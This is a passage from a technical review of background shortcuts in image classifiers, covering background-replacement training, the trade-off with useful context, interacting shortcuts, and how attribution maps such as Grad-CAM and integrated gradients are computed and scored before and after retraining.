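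In three of the tests, CLIP and Qwen3-VL beat every trained method, but the same CLIP model reached only 31.5% in the worst group on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the models did well on dogs because dogs are so common in their training data that the generated pictures resemble it, and because dog breeds have no strong link with particular settings. If so, a large pretrained model may make retraining unnecessary for common objects, but its success on dogs is little evidence of how it would do on gulls or machine parts.

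Telling a vision-language model to ignore the background takes much less compute than retraining it, but only partly solves the problem. Qwen3-VL did considerably better on Waterbirds with that instruction. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tried the same on videos that show a person doing one thing in a scene that suggests another. With a hand-written instruction to look only at the person, GPT-4o mini named the action suggested by the scene 4.75 percentage points less often. The best of 20 instructions that another language model wrote and revised reduced this by 9.85 points.

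On Spurious Vehicles, the set of generated cars and trucks, ordinary training reached 9.5% in the worst group, and no method without masks did better. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% and Chang and colleagues' method 87.5%. Roder and Schweighofer made this dataset themselves, with only about 2,000 images for training and validation. They designed it so that the usual pairings change completely between training and testing. The results show how much background replacement can achieve when other methods fail, but ordinary datasets will rarely be this extreme.

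### General augmentation is no substitute

People often change training images at random (augmentation) to make classifiers more robust, and it would be useful if this also removed background shortcuts. The heavy augmentation in Roder and Schweighofer's tests combined three popular techniques: mixup (blending images), CutMix (pasting patches) and colour jitter.

Retraining more than halved worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds without birds on mismatched backgrounds. On Spawrious, it lowered worst-group accuracy in all six tests, by 22 to 58 percentage points. On Spurious Vehicles, overall accuracy fell from 37.9% to 11.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four vehicle types.

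The network's accuracy on the Waterbirds validation images was about the same with and without the augmentation, so it had not simply failed to learn. Roder and Schweighofer hypothesize that these techniques strengthen the classifier's preference for the background, but they did not test this or determine which of the three techniques is responsible. The effect may depend on the network. With the vision transformer, the augmentation changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by no more than 3 points in either direction, roughly what could happen by chance.

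Colour changes alone probably do little against background shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues used colour jitter, random cropping and mirroring in all their training, but the network trained on ordinary photographs still had a background gap of 20 points.

### The background can be real evidence

The main objection to this retraining is that an object's surroundings often help identify it. In a small or blurred picture, the water may be the best evidence that a dark shape is a duck. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, argue that researchers are wrong to call such links "spurious". They show objects that are much harder to identify when cut out of their surroundings, especially at low resolution. They add that seeing a dog's owners may be essential for telling which particular dog is in a photograph.

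Janouskova and colleagues cite a study of ImageNet in which a classifier that saw only the background correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object classifier got wrong. Training a classifier to ignore backgrounds would therefore discard a lot of information. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so we can't tell from this result how useful backgrounds would be elsewhere.

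The tank example shows why the loss is greatest when the object is hard to see. If half of a tank is hidden and the object cue is right only 60% of the time, a classifier that ignores the sky will be right only 60% of the time. One that uses the sky will be right 95% of the time if the new photographs have the same mix of skies as the old ones.

Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off in videos of 50 kinds of human action. They cut the person out of each of 24,668 training videos and pasted them onto an unrelated scene, which doubled the training set. They then tested on ordinary videos and on videos that showed a person doing one action in a scene from a different action. Each cell in the table gives the result of training without the edited videos, then with them.

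| Network | Accuracy on ordinary videos | Swapped scenes: names the person's action | Swapped scenes: names the scene's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 49.9% → 46.6% | 9.6% → 14.7% | 23.4% → 14.4% |
| Person only | 23.5% → 23.3% | 23.3% → 21.9% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Whole video and person, features added | 52.2% → 39.7% | 12.8% → 24.3% | 20.4% → 7.7% |
| Whole video and person, features stacked | 51.5% → 43.0% | 12.8% → 23.2% | 19.8% → 8.6% |
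| Whole video and person, adjustable weights | 52.0% → 23.9% | 12.8% → 22.5% | 19.6% → 1.9% |

Training on the edited videos lowered every network's accuracy on ordinary videos. The standard network lost 3.4 points, while the network with adjustable weights lost 28, which brought its accuracy close to that of the network given only the person. On swapped scenes, every network except the person-only one improved.

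Removing the scene altogether halved the standard network's accuracy on ordinary videos. The drop probably overstates how much the scenery helps, because a mask that keeps only the person may also remove objects that are part of the action, such as a violin or a ball.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. In the tank example, the classifier that ignores the sky is right 85% of the time, so the one that uses only the sky is more accurate only if the sky matches the label in more than 85% of the photographs people give it.

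On ImageNet-9, training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on the original photographs and raised it by about 18 points on images with random backgrounds. On a mixture of the two, retraining improves average accuracy once images with random backgrounds make up more than $12.7/(12.7+18.0)$, or about 41%, of the total. For the standard video network, the figure is about 40%. These are only rough guides, because the images with random backgrounds also contain traces of pasting that real photographs lack.

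Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to optimise. Janouskova and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised mushrooms with high confidence from the background alone. In one picture this was probably because the background included a hand, and in another because a training photograph had been taken from almost the same viewpoint. Someone who wants to eat the mushroom should care about the evidence from the mushroom itself, even if the background is usually a reliable guide.

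### Keeping the background as a separate source of evidence

Janouskova and colleagues propose a way to keep the context without letting it take over. Their method first outlines the object with existing detection and segmentation models. One classifier then looks at the object and another at the background, and a small final step combines their answers. In one version, it adds up the scores that the two classifiers give to each class:

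$$\alpha\,z_{\text{object}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{background}}$$

The value of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is whatever works best on a validation set. The method can also include a classifier of the whole image as a fallback if the segmentation fails.

Janouskova and colleagues tested this on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong links between object and background, using new test photographs with unusual backgrounds. Cropping the image to the object raised accuracy by 5.5 points over a whole-image classifier, and the combined method raised it by 8. Part of the extra 2.5 points may come from the object rather than the background. The background classifier's input still showed a hole where the object had been, and the researchers think the shape of that hole explains why this classifier did so well.

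Keeping the two sources separate makes it easier to adapt a classifier to a new place. The ideal tank classifier adds a weight for the object and a weight for the sky, so someone who moves it to a place where the sky is uninformative could drop the sky's weight. A network retrained on varied backgrounds has no separate weight to drop. But if the validation and training images have the same link between object and background, the $\alpha$ that works best on the validation images will give the background too much influence in a new place.

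The method also has to segment every new image and run at least two classifiers on it. For datasets with many possible objects, such as ImageNet, it uses a whole-image classifier's top predictions to choose which objects to look for. If a misleading background pushes the correct answer out of those predictions, the method won't look for the right object.

### Fixing one shortcut can make another one worse

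Replacing backgrounds does not remove other clues, such as watermarks and nearby objects, and it can make their effect worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) described this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and built a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture combines a car, a background and a second object, and the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The training set has 4,000 pictures of each type of car, according to the paper's supplement, and *Inference Dynamics* reports that the background matches the type of car in 95% of them.

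To see both shortcuts at once, they measure how much accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is unusual, and when both are. A method that reduces the first drop may increase the second. Alavi observed this on UrbanCars with JTT, which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. JTT removed the drop for unusual backgrounds, but the drop for unusual objects grew to 16.4 points. Its accuracy in the worst group was still 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training.

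Alavi's explanation adds weights in the same way as the tank example. Suppose the tank photographs have a second shortcut, a watermark that appears on 90% of the pictures with a tank and 10% of those without. Its weight is the logarithm of 0.90/0.10, or 2.20, compared with 2.94 for the sky and 1.73 for the object. Each cell below shows the total for the correct label when the object cue is right. The classifier is correct if the total is positive.

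| Misleading clues | Original data | Skies made independent | Skies and watermarks made independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Sky only | 0.99 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Watermark only | 2.47 | −0.47 | 1.73 |
| Sky and watermark | −3.41 | −0.47 | 1.73 |

When trained on the original data, the classifier correctly labels pictures with a misleading watermark, because the sky and the tank together outweigh the watermark. After retraining on data where the sky is independent of the label, the classifier gets these pictures wrong. The watermark's weight hasn't changed, but the sky no longer helps and the tank alone doesn't outweigh the watermark.

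The worst total nevertheless rises from −3.41 to −0.47. Alavi proves more generally that, in a simple linear model, dealing with more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. Not every shortcut needs fixing, as long as the object outweighs all the remaining ones combined. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to draft the proofs and run the experiments, but simulations agreed closely with the theory.

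Results on real photographs were similar. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label in 95% of training images and a watermark matched the label in 90%, then trained ResNet-50 with different edits.

| Varied in training | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
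| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

Varying the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on birds with a misleading watermark, but raised worst-group accuracy by 26.9 points. The loss can be much larger when the object is hard to recognise. One test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, where a classifier could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone. Removing one shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in the groups where it had been counteracting another.

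Editing errors also do more harm when another shortcut remains. Alavi deliberately pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the training images without changing their labels. When only the background varied, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The wrong birds make the bird a less reliable clue, while the watermark stays as reliable as before. Varying both the background and the watermark made the network more tolerant of these errors.

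On UrbanCars, varying both the background and the second object raised worst-group accuracy to 94.1%, but this requires someone to know about both shortcuts. Alavi also tried a version in which language models compare the images a network gets wrong with those it labels confidently, and suggest how they differ. This version identified both shortcuts on UrbanCars and also reached 94.1%, although it chose its edits from a ready-made list that included the right ones.

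It is still unclear how several shortcuts interact in larger models. *MiMu* (2025) hypothesizes that a weak shortcut may reduce a model's reliance on a strong one when both are present, but says the effect of such interactions is unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to use unknown ones, and that the usual tests check only whether it avoids the known ones.

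## How do attribution maps show whether the evidence moved to the object?

Researchers make attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the classifier's output, for the same test images before and after retraining. They then compare how much of the attribution falls on the object.

The ideal tank classifier shows what attribution can add to an accuracy test, because each cue's weight is also its contribution. When both cues indicate a tank, the object contributes 1.73 of the total 4.67 in the classifier trained on the original data, or 37%. Replacing half of the skies raises the object's share to 64%, and replacing all of them raises it to 100%. Both retrained classifiers are 85% accurate on mismatched images, even though the one trained with half of the skies replaced still gets over a third of its evidence from the sky.

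A real network has no separate weights for the object and the sky, so researchers have to estimate the contributions.

### Computing the maps

Grad-CAM, a popular method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM combines them using gradients, which measure how fast the score for a class would change if the values in a feature map changed slightly.

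Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of cells. The weight of feature map $k$ is its average gradient:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The attribution of each cell is the weighted sum of all feature maps at that position, with negative totals set to zero:

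$$L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to feathers and has a weight of 0.8 for "waterbird", and another responds to water and has a weight of 0.3. A cell on the bird, with a feather value of 2 and a water value of 0, gets an attribution of 1.6. A cell on the lake, with a feather value of 0 and a water value of 3, gets 0.9. If retraining reduces the water feature's weight to zero, the lake no longer appears on the attribution map.

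ResNet-50 averages each feature map and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The cell totals therefore add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM removes the negative totals. But each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a cell at the edge of a bird also includes some of the lake.

Integrated gradients gives a score to every pixel. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and follows the class score $f$ while the baseline gradually turns into the image. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detour*, calculate the attribution of pixel $i$ in $m$ steps:

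$$I_i=(x_i-x'_i)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The steps are necessary because the gradient at the finished image can be misleading. Suppose the class score rises by the same amount as a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. For a pixel at brightness 0.9, the gradient is zero, although the pixel raised the score by 0.5. The average gradient from 0 to 0.9 is 0.5/0.9, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives the correct contribution of 0.5. With enough steps, the attributions of all pixels add up to the image's score minus the baseline's. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero.

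Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers one region at a time and measures how much the class score drops. If the mask $m_r$ is 1 inside region $r$ and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is a grey image, the attribution of the region is

$$O_r=f(x)-f\big(x\odot(1-m_r)+g\odot m_r\big)$$

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used for the explanations in their wolf and husky study, hides many random combinations of image regions. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible. Each region's weight is its attribution.

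| Method | What the attribution estimates | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | How strongly the features in a place support the class | Cell of a coarse grid |
| Integrated gradients | How much a pixel adds to the score as the baseline turns into the image | Pixel |
| Occlusion | How much the score drops when one region is hidden | Patch |
| LIME | How much a region adds, on average, when random other regions are hidden | Group of similar pixels |

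### Attention weights are something else

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and calculate attention weights, which people often display as heat maps. These look like attribution maps but measure something different. In each layer, a transformer updates its representation of patch $i$ with a weighted sum of information from all patches:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weight determines how much of that information the network passes on, but not how the information affects the class score. Suppose a lake patch has a weight of 0.9 and a bird patch has a weight of 0.1. If the lake's information would add 0.1 to the "waterbird" score with a weight of 1, and the bird's would add 5, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5. An attention map would highlight the lake, although most of the evidence comes from the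 bird.

Attention weights are also the same whichever class someone asks about, so they can't separate evidence for "waterbird" from evidence for "landbird". A transformer has many sets of these weights across its layers, and after the first layer each patch's representation contains information from other patches.

### Turning a map into a number

The simplest measure is the share of attribution that falls on the object. That share grows with the object's size even when the map is evenly spread. Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, proposed a score that corrects for this. Let $s_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$, $m_i$ its value in the object's mask, and $N$ the number of pixels. The object's share of the attribution and its share of the image are

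$$a=\frac{\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i$$

and the foreground score is

$$\frac{a-f}{1-f}$$

The numerator is the object's share of attribution minus the share it would receive if attribution were spread evenly over the image. The denominator is the largest possible value of that difference. An object that covers 20% of the image and receives 50% of the attribution scores $(0.5-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.375$.

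The next table gives more values for an object of this size and adds two other measures. Kwon and colleagues use the background attribution ratio, $1-a$, which is the background's share of all attribution. Nauen and colleagues, whose ForAug method pastes objects onto new backgrounds, use what they call foreground focus, $a/f$.

| Attribution on the object | Foreground score | Background attribution ratio | Foreground focus |
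|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.125 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 20% (even spread) | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The background attribution ratio doesn't correct for the object's size. If 80% of the attribution is on the object, the ratio is 0.20 whether the object covers 20% or 60% of the image, but the foreground score is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Foreground focus also corrects for size, but its maximum is 5 for an object that fills a fifth of the image and 2 for one that fills half, so images with small objects can dominate an average of this measure.

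A negative score only means that the object gets less attribution than its area would suggest. Kobs and Hotho interpret it as more reliance on the background than on the object, but an object that fills 80% of an image and gets 70% of the attribution has a score of −0.5. An object that covers 20% of an image and gets 40% of the attribution has a score of 0.25, although most of the attribution is on the background.

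The formula also assumes that no attribution is negative. Integrated gradients and occlusion can give negative values to regions that count against the class. If the object gets 6 and the sky gets −2, the object's share is 6/4, or 150%. Taking absolute values makes it 75%, and dropping the negative value makes it 100%. Either choice can be reasonable, but it has to be the same before and after retraining.

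The pointing game uses only the point with the highest attribution in each map and counts a hit if that point lies on the object. Somani and Prasad use it to test several attribution methods in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*. It is easy to calculate and understand, but it ignores the rest of the map. If the highest-attribution point is on a bird's beak, the image counts as a hit even when 90% of the attribution is on the lake.

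None of these measures requires the map to cover the whole object. A classifier that recognises a gull only by its beak can have a foreground score of 1. Somani and Prasad stress that attribution maps show what a classifier bases its decision on, not the object's outline.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing the original and retrained networks requires the same test images and attribution method. Somani and Prasad applied several methods to one unchanged ResNet-50 and compared the maps with the outlines of everyday objects. They measured overlap as the area shared by the thresholded map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. The overlap was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.44 for occlusion. Someone who used occlusion before retraining and Grad-CAM afterwards could therefore report a large improvement even if the network had not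 changed. The maps also differed from each other, with an overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME that was often below 0.4.

The maps also have to be for the same output class. Before retraining, a network may label a gull in a forest "landbird", and the map for that label may highlight the trees. After retraining, it may correctly label the gull "waterbird", with a map that highlights the gull. Comparing these two maps confuses a change in the label with a change in the evidence. Mapping the correct class both times avoids this.

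The object mask must come from a source other than the attribution map. Somani and Prasad use the highest and lowest points of attribution maps as prompts to locate the object for the segmentation model SAM 2. This can produce good outlines, but it would be circular as a test for background shortcuts. If the map highlights a lake, SAM 2 may outline the lake, and the attribution will then wrongly appear to fall on the object.

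Scores should cover a whole test set, because it is easy to find a few images where the map improved. For example, the ImageNet-9 comparison of saliency maps for two images does not show how often the attribution moved.

The test set should also include images where the object and background suggest different classes. When a gull is on a lake, a classifier can reach the right answer from either, so the position of the attribution has little to do with accuracy. When a gull is in a forest, relying on the background leads to errors, so researchers can check whether accuracy is higher when more of the attribution falls on the gull.

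### Birds, cars and products

Kobs and Hotho made one of the most complete before-and-after comparisons. They studied networks for image search, such as finding a shop's product from a customer's photograph. These networks turn each picture into a list of 128 numbers, so that pictures of the same item get similar lists. They don't output a label, but they can use the background much as a classifier does. If a seller photographs a bicycle in front of the same brick wall every time, the network can find the right bicycle by matching the wall.

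Kobs and Hotho used three photograph collections, Cars196 (cars in varied places), CUB200 (birds in their natural habitats), and Stanford Online Products (products sold on eBay). For each collection, they trained networks with five loss functions, once with the original pictures and once with a random new background in every training step. An existing segmentation model found the objects in the pictures. On a sample, its masks covered more than 90% of the area that people had marked by hand.

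The new backgrounds came from 100 stock photographs, and testing used a separate 100. The researchers measured search quality with a score that runs from 0 to 100% and is highest when the closest matches all show the right item. These values, from before and after retraining on varied backgrounds, are averages over the five loss functions, calculated from the individual results.

| Collection | Search score, original pictures | Search score, new backgrounds | Foreground score |
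|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 16.7% → 16.3% | 14.4% → 16.3% | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Birds | 19.7% → 19.7% | 12.2% → 16.4% | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Products | 39.3% → 29.6% | 6.3% → 22.1% | 0.10 → 0.28 |

The foreground score rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was one loss function on the cars, where the foreground score fell from 0.52 to 0.50 and the search score on new backgrounds fell too. Before retraining, performance dropped the most on new backgrounds for the collection with the lowest foreground score, and the least for the one with the highest. The maps were therefore consistent with the networks' behaviour, although three collections are too few to establish a general relationship.

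On the original product pictures, retraining lowered the search score by 6 to 18 points with every loss function. Sellers often photograph a product several times in the same place, so the background helped match these pictures. Kobs and Hotho argue that the higher score before retraining was misleading, because a customer's photograph will usually have a different background from the seller's. Imperfect masks may also explain part of the drop, since the masks they checked were missing up to a tenth of the object.

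Even after retraining, the networks still relied partly on the background. The average foreground score for birds was 0.32. If a bird covered a fifth of its picture, that score would put about 46% of the attribution on the bird and the rest on the background. The original networks' positive scores show only that the object got more attribution than its share of the picture's area, although Kobs and Hotho describe even those networks as focusing mostly on the foreground.

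### Ultrasound pictures of the heart

An ultrasound picture of the heart shows a fan-shaped area, the sector, on a black background with text and measurements around it. Before a program can analyse the heart, it has to recognise which view the picture shows. The surrounding text can indicate the view, but this text differs between hospitals and machines.

In *BackMix*, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) retrained ResNet-18 to recognise four such views. During training, they kept each sector and replaced everything around it with the surroundings of another training picture. Swapping the surroundings is easier here than with photographs, because the hole left by a removed sector can be black. Roder and Schweighofer describe their AutoBackSwap as an extension of this idea to natural images.

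The training set had 14,569 pictures from one hospital in Boston. One test set came from the same hospital, and the other had 2,565 pictures from 18 sites in 15 countries. The researchers made a Grad-CAM map for every test picture and calculated the share of attribution inside the sector. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy, same hospital | Accuracy, other sites | Attribution in the sector, other sites |
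|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| Black background | 96.2% | 89.8% | 80.8% |
| CutMix | 97.9% | 89.1% | 73.2% |
| SMA | 97.2% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 92.4% | 85.6% |

BackMix had the highest share of attribution in the sector and the highest accuracy at other sites, where it made about a third fewer errors than ordinary training. It lost 0.8 points at the original hospital, where the text was still a useful clue. CutMix, the patch-pasting method, had the lowest share of attribution in the sector but was the most accurate at the original hospital, so a comparison there alone would have favoured it.

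The shares don't correct for the size of the sector, so they look more reassuring than a foreground score would. If the sector filled 60% of each picture, an increase from 79.5% to 85.6% would correspond to a foreground score rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Bransby and colleagues also report that 94.3% of the most strongly highlighted pixels lay in the sector before retraining and 97.8% afterwards. Both figures are close to 100%, so good methods would differ little on this measure.

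The attribution moved even when only some of the training pictures had masks. With masks for 1% of them, the share of attribution in the sector at other sites rose from 79.5% to 81.4%, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 90.3%. With masks for 5%, the share was 83.0% and accuracy was 90.8%, and with masks for half, they were 84.9% and 91.7%. As more pictures had masks, the share rose at every step and accuracy at almost every step. This graded response is better evidence than a single comparison that the map tracks the effect of the new backgrounds.

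In the runs with few masks, Bransby and colleagues also weighted the edited pictures more heavily in training. If a fraction $q$ of the pictures have masks, each edited picture gets a weight of $1+\lambda(1-q)$ and each other picture gets $1-\lambda q$. With $q=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$, the weights are 1.95 and 0.95, which keep the average at 1. This raised accuracy at other sites from 90.8% to 91.4%, while the share of attribution in the sector barely changed (83.0% to 83.3%).

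### A thousand classes of photographs

Nauen and colleagues tested ForAug on all of ImageNet, using three attribution methods: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and integrated gradients. Training with ForAug raised the foreground focus of ResNets and two families of vision transformers, ViT and DeiT, under all three methods. Their agreement is more convincing than a result from a single method because integrated gradients works quite differently from the other two.

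Swin, another type of transformer, was an exception. In its Grad-CAM maps, the objects got less attribution than an even spread would give them. Nauen and colleagues suspect this comes from the way Swin works with Grad-CAM.

They also tested the networks on objects pasted at the centre of either their original backgrounds or random ones. For medium-sized objects, the accuracy lost by using a random background fell from 24.2 to 17.7 points for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. For ResNet-50 it fell only from 21.4 to 20.0, so its sensitivity to the background hardly changed on this test, even though its maps had improved.

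One reason may be that ForAug places objects at random positions and varies their size as well as changing the background, so networks learn to recognise objects away from the centre. Accuracy with ResNet-50 was on average 24.0% lower when the object was off-centre than when it was in the middle, and ForAug reduced this gap to 16.4%. A network that is better at finding objects may rely more on their pixels, whatever backgrounds it was trained on. The study doesn't measure how much each part of the method contributes to the change in the maps.

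### Better maps without better accuracy

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, examined how closely maps and accuracy go together. They trained many versions of a ResNet-50 with three kinds of measures against background shortcuts:

- Background scrambling keeps the object and its label but fills the background with noise or with its own pixels in random order.
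- Object removal paints over the object and trains the network to lower its probability for the original class.
- A map penalty raises the training loss when the class score is sensitive to pixels outside the object.

Chang and colleagues scored each map as a prediction of which pixels belong to the object, treating pixels with higher attributions as more likely to belong. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every object pixel has a higher attribution than every background pixel. A random map scores roughly the object's share of the image, so the measure does not correct for object size.

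The next table gives results for ImageNet-9. The last column shows how much the next-class backgrounds in Mixed-Next raised the probability of the class they came from, compared with the original photographs.

| Training | Map score, Mixed-Next | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Mixed-Next | Pull of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 82.0% | 47.5% | 10.1 points |
| Weak map penalty | 58.8% | 82.5% | 48.5% | 9.9 points |
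| Object removal | 58.7% | 80.5% | 50.0% | 7.4 points |
| Background scrambling | 61.6% | 83.5% | 53.3% | 9.2 points |
| All three | 61.2% | 81.9% | 55.5% | 6.8 points |
| Strong map penalty | 61.2% | 80.8% | 45.9% | not given |

Of the single measures, background scrambling gave the highest accuracy and the best map score, but object removal did more to reduce the network's dependence on the background. Chang and colleagues suggest that scrambling also helps the network learn better features of the object, since each object appears more often in training. That would improve its accuracy and its maps without fully removing the shortcut.

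Across all the trained networks, the map score had no positive relationship with accuracy on the original photographs. On Mixed-Next, where the background always contradicts the label, the map score accounted for about 40% of the variation in accuracy.

The relationship was much weaker on Waterbirds. Here the researchers tested birds on the wrong type of background.

| Training | Map score, mismatched birds | Accuracy, mismatched birds |
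|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 76.1% |
| Weak map penalty | 55.0% | 77.6% |
| Object removal | 48.4% | 85.6% |
| Background scrambling | 50.6% | 80.7% |
| All three | 50.2% | 90.6% |
| Strong map penalty | 57.7% | 72.4% |

Object removal raised accuracy by 9.5 points but barely changed the maps. The strong penalty produced the best maps in the table but the lowest accuracy. Across all the networks, the map score accounted for only 8% of the variation in accuracy on mismatched birds. On wildlife camera photographs, it accounted for 16% of the variation at places absent from training and 7% at places included in training.

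The results for the strong penalty are perhaps the easiest to explain, because the penalty acts directly on the network's sensitivity to background pixels, which is close to what the map measures. Training can therefore improve the map without the network learning a better rule for recognising birds. Background replacement doesn't use the map, so the map is a more independent check on that method.

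The SMA method in the ultrasound table had a similar problem. Kwon and colleagues designed it to separate a network's internal features of the object from those of the background and shuffle them between images. On five common pairs, such as sheep on grass and boats on water, it gave a lower background attribution ratio than three other kinds of augmentation. In the ultrasound tests at other sites, it raised the share of attribution inside the sector from 79.5% to 81.9%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 88.7% to 88.0%.

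### Which part of the background?

A foreground score treats everything outside the object alike. It can't tell someone whether a network uses the water, the sky or a watermark, and looking through hundreds of maps to find out would take a long time. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose a summary called a Segment Attribution Table. A segmentation model first divides each image into named parts, such as "person", "rock" and "sky". For a part $j$ that consists of $Z_j$ pixels, the table records the average attribution per pixel:

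$$\bar s_j=\frac{1}{Z_j}\sum_{i\in j}s_i$$

The program then ranks the parts of each image by their average attribution per pixel, with 1 for the highest, and averages each part's rank over all images. Because the attribution is per pixel, a large sky doesn't rank high merely because of its size. For methods that produce negative values, Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of the average.

One experiment used photographs of actions that usually take place in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. One network was trained on these photographs alone, while the other was also given photographs with different settings and some ordinary augmentation. With the added training data, the person's average rank improved from 2.25 to 1.91 for climbing, from 4.21 to 3.88 for diving and from 4.32 to 3.87 for fishing. In the climbing pictures, rock fell from first place to fourth. Water and sky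 still ranked above the person in the diving pictures, so much of the shortcut remained.

A second experiment tested whether the tables can detect a shortcut before it lowers accuracy. Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They then ranked the watermark among 12 parts, such as eyes, mane and stripes, on test images that were all watermarked.

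| Zebra training pictures with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 100% | about 1.5 |

At 25%, the watermark already ranked first, but accuracy on test images with and without it differed by only 3.6 points. When every zebra in the training set had a watermark, the difference was 50 points, because the network labelled every picture without one as a horse. The networks in the middle of the table used a shortcut that barely showed in their accuracy, like the ideal tank classifier after someone replaces half of the skies.

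The ranks depend on which parts someone asks the segmentation model to find, and on how often it finds them. In 100 pictures of chihuahuas, it found a tongue in only 14. Averaged over those 14, the tongue ranked about as high as the nose. When Hinns and Martens ranked the tongue last in the other 86, it dropped to tenth place out of 12. Averaging only over the images where a part is found can make a rare part look important for the whole class, while ranking missing parts last can hide a shortcut that appears in only a few images.

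## When does an attribution map give the wrong verdict?

An attribution map can mislead by highlighting the object when the classifier still uses a shortcut, or by highlighting the background when the classifier has learned a sound rule. To study these errors, researchers need networks whose behaviour they know without relying on a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such networks by planting shortcuts in the training data.

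### Planted shortcuts

The researchers trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. In one case, the hand X-rays of the "pre-puberty" class carried the letters "MGH".

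They then measured how strongly each network relied on the signal. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x_c$ the same image with signal $c$ added, and $j$ the class that carried the signal in training. The spurious score of a classifier $f$ is

$$P\big(f(x_c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big)$$

If the tag changes the label of 180 out of 200 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

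The researchers made maps with four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The plain gradient is the gradient of the class score at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive values as it passes gradients back through the network. They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

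| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Map of a relying network on an image with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal alone | The map finds the signal |
| Unknown signal | Maps of a relying and a normal network on an image without the signal | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | Maps of a normal and a relying network on an image with the signal | A normal network looks as if it relied on the signal |
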